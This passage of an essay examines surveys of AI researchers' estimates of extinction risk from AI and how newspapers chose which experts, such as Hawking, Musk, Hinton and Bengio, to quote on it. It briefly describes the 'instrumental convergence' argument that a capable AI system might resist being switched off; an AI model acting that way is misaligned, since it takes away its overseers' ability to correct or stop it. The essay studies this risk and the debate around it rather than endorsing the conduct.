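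Marcus took a position between the two sides. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the constant focus on extinction had made AI's real harms worse, but he defended Coxon against people who were spreading falsehoods about Coxon's career. Marcus thought that Coxon's roughly three years inside the two companies allowed him to testify to what people there believed, but that some of his other claims were speculative or outside his expertise. Marcus complained that the media rarely draw this distinction. He was applying the narrow outsider objection again, but he used it to sort Coxon's claims instead of dismissing all of them.

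Critics who made the distraction objection gained some unexpected allies. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for groups that want stronger governance of AI, tested messages on 1,063 people in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They concluded that campaigns built on extinction had not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. They favoured talking about present harms because they thought it would work better, which was quite different from Gebru's reason.

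Expert opinion had meanwhile diverged further. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. That is more than a million times Ng's 2023 estimate, which covered a century. Both men work in AI, so the outsider objection doesn't help in choosing between their estimates.

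## What AI researchers said in surveys

Surveys of AI researchers are a better guide to opinion across the field than hand-picked quotations. They also help show whether researchers in general grew more worried between 2015 and 2023, with Hinton and Bengio voicing that wider change, or whether opinion stayed much the same and the field's most famous members began to speak out.

The main surveys leave a gap in 2014 and 2015. One finished shortly before Hawking's article, two date from 2016, and later ones run to the end of 2024.

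### The most-cited researchers, 2012–2013

In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller put the same questions to four groups. Two were participants in specialist conferences, the third was members of the Greek AI society, and the fourth was the 100 most cited living AI scientists, 29 of whom answered. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. It asked respondents to assume that such AI would one day exist and to assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

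The most-cited scientists gave "on balance good" the highest average probability, 40 per cent, and existential catastrophe 8 per cent. Luke Muehlhauser reported both figures in December 2014 in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He wrote "just 8%", although he ran MIRI and had no reason to play the danger down. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Dafoe and Russell made the same 29 answers sound much worse by pointing out that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that AI's effect would be bad or extremely bad.

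Both descriptions are accurate. They differ because "on balance bad" includes many futures in which humans do not go extinct, and because an average is different from a count of people above a threshold. "More than half" of 29 may be as few as 15 people.

The average estimate for existential catastrophe was 18 per cent across all four groups but 8 per cent among the eminent scientists, so the conference audiences were more pessimistic. That gives some support to the critics of 2015, who said that the alarm came from people at the edge of the field. But the eminent scientists had hardly dismissed the risk, and Muehlhauser had published their 8 per cent figure two months before Popular Science published the claim that AI researchers knew better than Gates.

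### Etzioni's poll of the fellows

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, an honour for people who have usually contributed to the field for at least ten years. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and then asked "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows answered, or 41 per cent, a high rate for this kind of survey. Their answers were:

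| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he added the 54 fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years" to the 20 who had chosen "never", for a total of 92.5 per cent of respondents.

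Russell was one of the 54 who said superintelligence was more than 25 years away. He and Dafoe replied that Etzioni had completely misconstrued Russell's answer, since Russell also thought superintelligence was a threat. Bostrom would have counted as unworried too, because he thought the experts in his own survey had given too little weight to late dates. Russell and Dafoe wrote that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI ...", a figure that adds the same 54 people to the six who expected superintelligence within 25 years.

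The same 54 people make up most of the respondents behind both headlines, and they had said only that superintelligence would take more than 25 years. A fellow who expected it in 2045 would have chosen the same answer as one who expected it in 2500. Dafoe and Russell's alternative headline also slightly overstates the data, since a person can expect something to happen without thinking it inevitable, but they offered it to make a point.

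Dafoe and Russell's main objection was that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. He promised to report what "the people who should really know" thought of the danger, but he asked them only when superintelligence would arrive. Treating their answers as views on the danger assumes that nobody worries about anything more than 25 years away. The two replied that, by the same reasoning, people would ignore climate change.

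The climate comparison works if preparation takes decades and people know roughly what to prepare for. Russell believed both, while Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars showed that he didn't believe the second. The poll can't settle that disagreement, but it is decent evidence on the narrower point that none of the 80 eminent researchers expected superintelligence within ten years. That would have been useful context for anyone who had read Musk's deleted forecast.

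Etzioni responded on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that claims about AI risk should rest on data and that his article had offered a unique set. He did not explain how a question about dates measured fear. Dafoe was not a neutral judge either, because he was helping to run a competing survey that year.

### The same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023

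Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led the competing survey, which asked about danger directly, and has repeated it three times since. In 2016 her team invited everyone who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two main machine learning conferences, and 352 people, about 21 per cent, took part. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 people answered almost identical questions, a response rate of 17 per cent. In October 2023 the team added four more publication venues, wrote to about 20,000 researchers and got 2,778 responses, or 15 per cent.

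*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives results from surveys that included a question similar to Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The definition of high-level machine intelligence is more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, because machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer for the worst outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

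The average changed more, falling from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. The share of researchers who gave extinction or something as bad at least a 10 per cent chance fell from 48 to 38 per cent. The 2023 average is close to the 8 per cent that the most-cited scientists gave a decade earlier, though the comparison is rough because the groups and definitions differ. Still, there is little sign in these numbers that the field had grown much more afraid.

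The 2022 and 2023 surveys are especially useful because of their timing. The first closed in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, and the second opened four months after the Statement on AI Risk. The pause letter, Hinton's resignation and a year of surprising new products came between them. In 2022 researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2060, and in 2023 they gave the same chance by 2047. That date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. Yet researchers did not report more risk in 2023, and by some measures they reported less. This is also evidence against the assumption behind Etzioni's headline, that researchers who think superintelligence is distant must be unworried, since the expected date moved much closer and the median level of concern did not change.

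Support for giving AI safety research a higher priority did rise, but mostly before Hinton spoke. In 2016, 49 per cent of respondents thought society should give it a higher priority, compared with 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. Respondents in the later surveys also rated the problem Russell had described in 2014, that an advanced system gives people "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", as more important than respondents had in 2016.

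Surveys by researchers outside AI Impacts, several of which Grace and colleagues summarise, got answers in the same broad range. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and others put a similar question to NeurIPS and ICML authors. The 524 who replied, out of 2,652, gave a median probability of 2 per cent to an extremely bad outcome. In 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Julian Michael and others asked language-processing researchers whether AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six per cent agreed, though only 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part.

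### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The fullest press account is *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in the six venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses after removing people it had invited by mistake.

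This time the median probability researchers gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent on the same question in 2023. The average was about 18 per cent. The expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier again, to 2042.

Much of the doubling in the median comes from people's habit of answering in round numbers. They tend to choose 1, 5, 10 or 20 per cent, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few more people choose the higher figure. In 2024, 51 per cent of researchers put the chance at 10 per cent or more, compared with about 47 per cent in 2023, by a rough calculation from that year's three versions of the question. Opinion probably did move towards concern, but by much less than the doubling implies, and a lower response rate could account for some of the change.

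If researchers' views did change, they changed more than a year after the 2023 warnings. The change could be a delayed response to Hinton and Bengio, a reaction to another year of better models, or both. The survey did not ask people why they had changed their minds, so the cause is unknown.

Here are the surveys that asked about harm:

| Survey | Invited | Response rate | What respondents judged | Result |
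|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 100 most-cited AI scientists | 29% | Existential catastrophe, if machines match people at most professions | Average 8% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 21% | Extremely bad long-run outcome, if machines beat people at every task | Median 5% |
| Zhang and others, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 20% | Extremely bad outcome of high-level machine intelligence | Median 2% |
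| Michael and others, 2022 | Language-processing researchers | 5% | Whether a catastrophe like nuclear war is plausible this century | 36% agree |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 17% | As in 2016 | Median 5%, average 14% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors from six venues | 15% | As in 2016 | Median 5%, average 9% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | Authors from six venues | 10% | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, average 18% |

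The figures in the last row come from the more direct question, so they are comparable with the 5 per cent median for that question in 2023, not with the 9 per cent average in the row above.

### Wording

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take part in 2023 but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built, and thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

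Dietterich was right that the assumption matters. A quarter of the fellows Etzioni surveyed had said that superintelligence would never arrive, and someone with that view may put the risk at 5 per cent if it does arrive while putting the overall risk near zero. But the 2023 survey also asked for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or disempowerment, without asking respondents to assume anything, and the median was again 5 per cent. Dietterich's other criticism is harder to answer. He doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and nobody asked them to justify their numbers.

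Van Erven's point about mechanism is relevant to newspaper headlines that gave a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The direct question covers extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so some respondents may have had in mind a world in which people survive but no longer decide anything. The 5 per cent figure doesn't separate the two outcomes.

Small changes in wording also have large effects on the dates. In 2023, researchers asked for the year by which machines had a 50 per cent chance of surpassing people gave answers about 17 years away on average. Researchers asked for the probability for particular years gave answers that implied 34 years. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50 per cent chance was 2116 instead of 2047, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. Adamczewski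 (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning the answers into a single date requires several judgement calls, which is probably why Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey and Grace and colleagues give 2060.

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in a study published in 2025. Portfolio reports that when respondents could answer freely, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with a 5 per cent median, since someone can think there is a one-in-twenty chance of disaster in the long run and still worry more about deepfakes. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 86 per cent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while scenarios about powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked much lower. The distraction objection seems to have had plenty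 of support among researchers who also thought extinction was possible.

### Who answers

Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey. She told Scientific American that people who get little e-mail and people keen to have their voices heard were more likely to reply. She also noticed that the six venues the survey drew from did not include the main AI ethics conferences, so researchers who shared her priorities were less likely to be invited.

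When 85 or 90 per cent of people don't reply, their views could in principle reverse the result. In *FAQ* (2025), Grace gives reasons to doubt that they would. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95 per cent of those who answered one question in 2023 finished the survey. Her best evidence is that researchers who said they had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as everyone else. People who have thought so little about a topic are unlikely to fill in a survey to campaign on it. Only about a tenth called the topic a particular interest or had thought about it more than that.

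There is also evidence of bias in the other direction. People who took their first degree in Asia replied less often than average and gave higher risk estimates. Researchers at the companies building the most capable models were probably underrepresented in the 2024 results, because those companies publish less than they used to. These researchers may be more or less worried than the other respondents. In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published filmed interviews that included some of them. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent or more and thought that absurdly high. But Palisade acknowledges that its twelve interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, and many work on safety.

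Another objection concerns conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy, which supports effective altruist causes, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the paper thanks Tegmark, Tallinn and Hendrycks among dozens of others. Grace answers that money for such work is easy to find, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the funding went to paying respondents to reduce bias. The anonymised answers are public, so critics can recalculate the medians, which is a better safeguard than her assurances.

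Some conclusions hold even when the response rate is very low. If everyone who ignored the 2023 invitation thought the danger was nil, the respondents would still include about a thousand published AI researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance. This refutes the claim that no real expert is worried, but it is nowhere near enough to show that most experts are.

Whom a survey asks matters more than how many of them reply. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey in which MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 kinds of harm. The specialists thought that, on current trends, 18 of the 24 had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The study counts $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, a much lower bar than extinction,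 and people who specialise in a risk tend to take it seriously. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts. The highest estimates of the risk, 60 to 80 per cent, came from three mathematics professors, whose inclusion a critic in 2015 would have questioned.

### Experts in AI are not experts in forecasting

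Even a perfect sample of AI researchers would show only what they believe, which may be a poor guide to what will happen. Muehlhauser warned in 2014 that their record at predicting progress in AI was mixed at best, and cited an analysis of more than 1,000 technology forecasts in which those based on quantitative trends did better than those based on expert opinion. The expected arrival date of high-level machine intelligence moved by 13 years in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so at least one of the two dates was badly wrong. In 2023 researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. Nine months later a DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which made that ordering look doubtful.

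In a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and others, which Grace and colleagues summarise, superforecasters (people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments) gave AI a median 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, while the AI experts gave 3 per cent. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, so it is unclear how well their skill applies to an event without precedent. Karger's team also found that college graduates' estimates could differ by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether they first saw examples of very unlikely events. Trained researchers may be less affected by such examples, but they are unlikely to be immune.

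Researchers' answers also vary widely. In the December 2024 survey, a quarter put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 25 per cent or more. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concluded that "the field can't agree on anything", which is a fair comment on the numbers. Quoting a median of 5 or 10 per cent as the view of AI researchers therefore gives a false impression of a shared estimate. Few other scientific fields would produce so wide a spread on a question about their own subject.

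### What the unworried had read

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey e-mailed to 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, of whom 111 responded. Respondents gave their opinions and said how well they knew certain ideas, including "instrumental convergence", the term for Bostrom's argument about why a capable system might resist being switched off. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The participants who worried least about catastrophe were also the least familiar with such ideas.

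On a first reading, this reverses the outsider objection. The researchers whose calm was supposed to reassure the public knew a lot about building AI but often did not know the argument they were thought to have rejected. That would help explain why so many replies to Hawking were about conscious robots.

Another explanation for the correlation is that people who are already worried read about safety, while people who think the subject is silly don't. Researchers can be unfamiliar with safety terms and still be right about the risk. Field's sample also included safety researchers he reached through a fellowship he took part in. They made up about a tenth of the respondents, knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they probably account for part of the pattern. Grace and colleagues found the same tendency in their much larger sample, where people who had thought more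 about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes.

The word "worried" only loosely describes Field's respondents. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Were the experts worried?

AI researchers surveyed around 2015 generally thought disaster was unlikely and a long way off, but few thought it impossible. Sofge's claim in 2015 that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence creeping up on them fits this evidence fairly well, since most of the fellows Etzioni polled a year later thought it was more than 25 years off. But many readers wrongly concluded that real experts saw no danger. The most-cited scientists had already given existential catastrophe an average probability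 of 8 per cent, and in 2016 at least half of the conference authors who answered gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5 per cent or more. Most of these conference authors expected good results from AI, and half saw no need to give safety research more priority.

A large minority of AI researchers were worried in 2023, but the field as a whole was less worried than a reader of the Statement on AI Risk might have supposed. In a survey that October, 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and 55 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The survey also asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Six months after the pause letter, only 5 per cent chose "much slower", while 30 per cent chose "somewhat slower" and 39 per cent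 chose a faster pace. By the end of 2024 the field was evenly split, with 34 per cent favouring faster progress and 34 per cent slower.

Support among researchers for slowing AI development may have grown since then. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly four in ten of the 103 researchers polled by the website Cybernews in October 2026 wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which may describe the same poll, reports that more than half would slow or stop it. A sample of 103 is too small to count for much against the earlier surveys.

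The median AI researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in October 2023 as in 2016, so Hinton's and Bengio's warnings did not reflect growing fear across the field. Both say they changed their minds around the time of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Most of their colleagues, using the same systems, revised their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive but barely changed their estimates of the danger.

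## Who the newspapers quoted

Unlike a survey, which counts every researcher's reply equally, a newspaper headline has room for only one or two names. Most people learned what AI researchers thought, if at all, from the people editors chose to name. The public could therefore have heard from new messengers in 2023 even though the median researcher had hardly become more worried.

Several teams have counted names, sources or themes in large collections of AI news, and headlines show whom editors put first on a given day. Together, these give some idea of whether scientists replaced celebrities in the news, but they can't show whether readers believed anyone.

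### One article, two printings

The Huffington Post first published the article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek on 19 April 2014, under the title "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines", and it got little attention. On 1 May The Independent printed almost the same text under a headline that began with Stephen Hawking's name, and newspapers in many countries reported that Hawking had warned about AI.

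The two printings are the closest thing to an experiment in the evidence from 2014. They had the same argument and authors, and appeared 12 days apart. Hawking was a named author both times, so his involvement alone can't explain the difference. The first title was about machines, but The Independent's presented the article as Stephen Hawking's view, which other newspapers could report as news without going into the argument.

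The two printings differed in more than their headlines. The Independent was a national newspaper whose editors chose what to print. In 2014 the Huffington Post ran posts from a huge number of unpaid contributors, and any one post could easily go unnoticed. The Independent's readers were mostly British and the Huffington Post's mostly American, and Hawking was a national figure in Britain. The first printing may also have helped the second, if an editor in London found the text there.

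The film is a weaker explanation, because both versions appeared when it was new to their readers. *Transcendence* opened in the United States on the weekend of the first printing and in Britain on 25 April.

Nobody can say how much of the attention was due to Hawking and how much to The Independent without an experiment in which half the newspaper's readers saw the same page with a headline that did not mention him. The phrase "little attention" also doesn't give a count. Russell, a leading AI researcher, was on the byline of both printings, but neither headline named him.

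### The regulars

Musk appeared regularly in AI news in the years after his first warnings. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen, Nielsen and a colleague, examined 760 articles about AI that six British news outlets had published over eight months. Nearly 12 per cent of them, or about 90 articles, mentioned Musk, a figure also reported in the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

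Some of the 90 articles that mentioned Musk were probably about the self-driving features of his company's cars rather than his warnings about AI. Nearly 60 per cent of all the articles covered companies' products, announcements and initiatives, including running shoes and sex robots. British readers in 2018 were much more likely to read that AI would improve a phone than that it would cause human extinction. A third of the sources came from industry and about 17 per cent from universities.

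The same group then looked at which academics got into the news, in *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019). They used Google Scholar to find the 150 most-cited academics in AI and related fields in Britain and the same number in the United States, then dropped one British scholar because of unreliable data. They searched for each name in 34 British and 80 American news outlets, from 1980 to September 2019.

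| Group of scholars | UK citations | UK news mentions | US citations | US news mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most cited | 27.4% | 7.5% | 20.2% | 3.6% |
| Ten most often in the news | 9.1% | 76.9% | 7.9% | 70.0% |
| Those with jobs in companies (20 in UK, 29 in US) | 15.0% | 56.6% | 19.3% | 71.9% |

Scientific standing, as measured by citations, had no significant relation to news mentions in a statistical model that allowed for gender, field and length of career. Working for a company was the best predictor of mentions and was associated with about 35 times as many in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, though both estimates are very uncertain. More than half of the scholars never appeared in the news. Of the 12 with more than 30 mentions, nine had strong ties to industry and two were philosophers, so the press was already accepting people from outside computer science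 as experts on AI.

Hinton's and Bengio's citation counts are unlikely to explain how often newspapers quoted them. Hinton's job at Google gave him a much better chance of being in the news.

Journalists explained part of the pattern in interviews. They were short of time and went back to people who had already given them quick, usable quotations, and some reused quotations from other newspapers. Brennen and colleagues concluded that a researcher who appears in one article is likely to appear in several more. The same habit probably kept the early warners in print. In October 2017, a Financial Times writer covering a DeepMind program that had taught itself the board game Go still cited Musk's three-year-old remark about summoning the demon.

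### Canada's experts on AI

Hinton and Bengio both worked in Canada, a country the Reuters Institute's counts do not cover. *Entraîner l'actualité*, by Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, does cover it, using 7,244 articles from 2012 to 2021 in two French-language newspapers (La Presse and Le Devoir), two English-language newspapers (the Globe and Mail and the Toronto Star) and the magazine Maclean's. The researchers used software to identify the people and organisations named, and interviewed 14 journalists about how they covered AI.

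*News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), a short article published in April 2023 by three members of the team, gives some of the counts. Bengio was mentioned nearly 500 times in 344 articles, and only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Musk and Zuckerberg, appeared more often. The most-cited critical voice was Hawking, with 71 mentions, about seven a year across all five publications. Hinton was also among the most frequent sources, especially in the English-language papers, while Bengio appeared more in the French ones.

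The three authors describe Bengio, Hinton and their colleague Joëlle Pineau as advocates for developing and deploying AI. One journalist told the authors that nobody could be better placed to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". Choosing sources this way applies the outsider objection, and it gave Hawking a small part in the coverage and Bengio a large one.

These figures make the shift from celebrities to scientists look different in Canada. Bengio, who warned readers there in 2023 that AI might be catastrophic, had been explaining it to them for years, usually as good news. Readers who had accepted his authority on what AI could do for medicine or the economy could hardly dismiss him as an outsider when he turned to its dangers. Hawking's warning could not surprise anyone in the same way, because he had no earlier enthusiasm for AI to give up.

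This argument calls for caution because the software counted names, not opinions. Bengio had long talked about some of AI's dangers too, and an article in which he did so counts towards the 344 as much as one in which he praised a start-up. So "advocate" is the researchers' judgment of what scientists like him generally said, not something they measured in each article. The search terms also brought in video game reviews and stories about an insurance company called iA, which enlarge the corpus but don't add to Bengio's total.

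Frequent quotation also doesn't show that readers trusted Bengio, and the team did not ask them what they thought of him. Some people who had followed him closely trusted him no more after he changed his position than they had before. In the April 2023 article, published a few weeks after Bengio signed the pause letter, Dandurand and colleagues objected that the letter was a distraction and partly a way to promote "responsible AI". They saw him as a longtime spokesman for a network of laboratories, companies and government funders, and they considered his warning more publicity.

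A columnist for the Canadian business site The Logic later reported an argument by someone named Janssen that scaremongering had left Canadians with little understanding of AI and made them slower to adopt it. Janssen held Bengio and Hinton mainly responsible for this "negative narrative". The columnist, a Montrealer, found it almost sacrilegious to criticise Bengio, which suggests that Bengio is highly regarded in the city.

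### Hinton as a newcomer in Britain

The British press gives a different impression. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles containing "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence". She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017, and read roughly 200 from British newspapers. She noted who dominated in each period but did not count names.

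At first the newspapers quoted futurists and philosophers. The earliest British article, from 2007, was about a television series whose guests included Bostrom. In 2012 Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, helped to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies, and he was prominent for years afterwards. Hawking's article came out in 2014, and from 2015 Musk's name appeared more often alongside Rees's and Bostrom's. Nerlich describes Hinton as "a new player" who entered the field in 2023.

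If Hinton was new to British readers, the idea of a trusted source who changed position works much less well outside Canada. But Nerlich's method would make him look new even if British newspapers had covered him before, because a search for "existential risk" would find only articles that mentioned him in connection with it. It would miss, for example, a 2016 article about his work on speech recognition.

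The search terms also favour some of the other names. Rees's centre has "existential risk" in its name, so almost any article about AI that mentioned the centre would qualify. Bostrom's subject was existential risk. Musk usually spoke of an "existential threat", and Hawking told the BBC about the end of the human race, so reports that stuck to their words could easily be missing. The 2014 article mentions Rees's centre, which is probably how it got into the collection. Nerlich's history is a good guide to who was discussing AI under the heading of existential risk, but it probably understates how much of the public alarm came from Musk and Hawking.

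Her articles also show how loosely newspapers used the word "expert". In August 2017 Musk and 115 founders of robotics and AI companies signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. The Guardian reported in its headline that Musk was leading "116 experts", counting him as one, although critics had told the public two years earlier that he was no expert on AI.

### More warnings after ChatGPT

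The largest study of the period around the 2023 warnings, *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024), gathered 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, but did not count names. Eight of the sites are American, five British and five Indian. The articles run from the end of May 2022 to the end of May 2023, with the release of ChatGPT in the middle.

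The monthly average rose from 132 articles before ChatGPT's release to 842 after it, a little over six times as many, although the abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The team analysed the articles with software that sorts sentences by the kind of situation they describe and labels the parts, such as the speaker and topic of a warning. Warnings tripled as a share of these situations after the release. The share of articles with any language of danger rose more modestly, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent.

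There was also more coverage of statements and of people in positions of leadership, and Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that journalists were quoting experts and executives more often. In 18 per cent of the warnings, the words describing the speaker included "AI". Some of these descriptions probably presented the speaker as someone who knew the field, as "AI experts" would, but "AI company executives" would also count. The team did not report how this share changed over time.

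Two of the researchers also read 400 sentences about danger, half from before the release and half from after. The share that presented AI as the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two-thirds. Much of the increase came from sentences about particular abuses such as fraud. The share describing vague threats from AI in general also doubled, to nearly 30 per cent. The warnings from Hinton and Bengio would belong partly in this last group, but the study does not separate extinction from other broad fears.

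The timing also makes it hard to credit Hinton with the press's turn towards warnings. ChatGPT came out five months before he left Google, and the collection ends the day after the Statement on AI Risk, so his warnings could have affected only the last month of a six-month period. The team also left out newspapers that charge for access, including The New York Times, which broke the story of his departure. It is quite possible that the press turned towards warnings before Hinton did, and that this made editors readier to give him space.

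Even so, more than half of the articles published after ChatGPT's release used no language of danger. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports that research has generally found AI news to be positive and led by industry.

### Whose name led in 2023

Large news organisations ran very different headlines about the three main warnings of 2023, though this comparison is based on a small set of headlines rather than a count.

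News coverage presented the pause letter as Musk's, although the Future of Life Institute put Bengio and Russell at the top of its list of signatories. The New York Times began its headline with "Elon Musk and Others", and the BBC, The Guardian, CNN and Reuters also put his name first. The Globe and Mail report linked in Dandurand and colleagues' article had his name in its web address. When researchers cited in the letter rejected it a few days later, Reuters called it a "Musk-backed campaign". Most readers would have had to read well past the headline to learn that Bengio, the person Canadian journalists had turned to for a decade, had also signed.

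The first big warning of 2023 reached much of the public as a celebrity warning, even though more AI researchers backed it than any warning from 2014. Being seen that way probably lost it some readers, because Musk had become so divisive.

Hawking's name had been enough in 2014, but Hinton needed a label that told people why they should care. The New York Times headline on his departure was "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead", and the BBC and The Guardian also used the word "godfather". The New York Times headline left out his name, which few readers would have recognised, and used the nickname, which was easy to understand.

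The New York Times headline about Geoffrey Hinton in May 2023, "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead," gave readers two reasons to believe him. "Godfather" conveyed expertise, and "Leaves Google" conveyed trustworthiness. A retired professor with the same knowledge but no job to leave would have made a much weaker story.

Hinton also had the advantage of knowing the reporter. Cade Metz, who wrote the New York Times article, had published a book about the pioneers of neural networks in 2021, with Hinton as a central character. Nguyen and Hekman, in a study cited by Ryazanov and colleagues, found that a few journalists write a disproportionate share of AI news. Metz had written more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in their sample, which covered four American and British outlets over 11 years. Having talked to Metz for years, Hinton was in a good position to have his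 warning taken seriously and put on the front page.

Most headlines about the Statement on AI Risk named no one. The New York Times attributed the warning to "industry leaders", The Washington Post to "tech leaders", and the BBC and The Guardian to "experts". All four were describing the same list of signatories, with Hinton and Bengio at the top and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic close behind. Readers told that experts fear extinction will tend to ask whether the experts are right, while readers told that industry leaders fear it may first ask what those leaders stand to gain. In 2015 a few sentences from Gates had made headlines around the world, but in 2023 he was one of many signatories.

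### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed. So did Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the musician will.i.am, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Musk did not sign, and neither did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the 2023 statement.

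Editors now had famous scientists and famous non-scientists on the same list, and many chose the non-scientists. The Associated Press began its headline with "Prince Harry, Meghan". The Guardian's headline said that the couple had joined "AI pioneers", which told readers that scientists were involved but named none. Both headlines could have named Hinton, who had won the Nobel Prize in Physics the year before.

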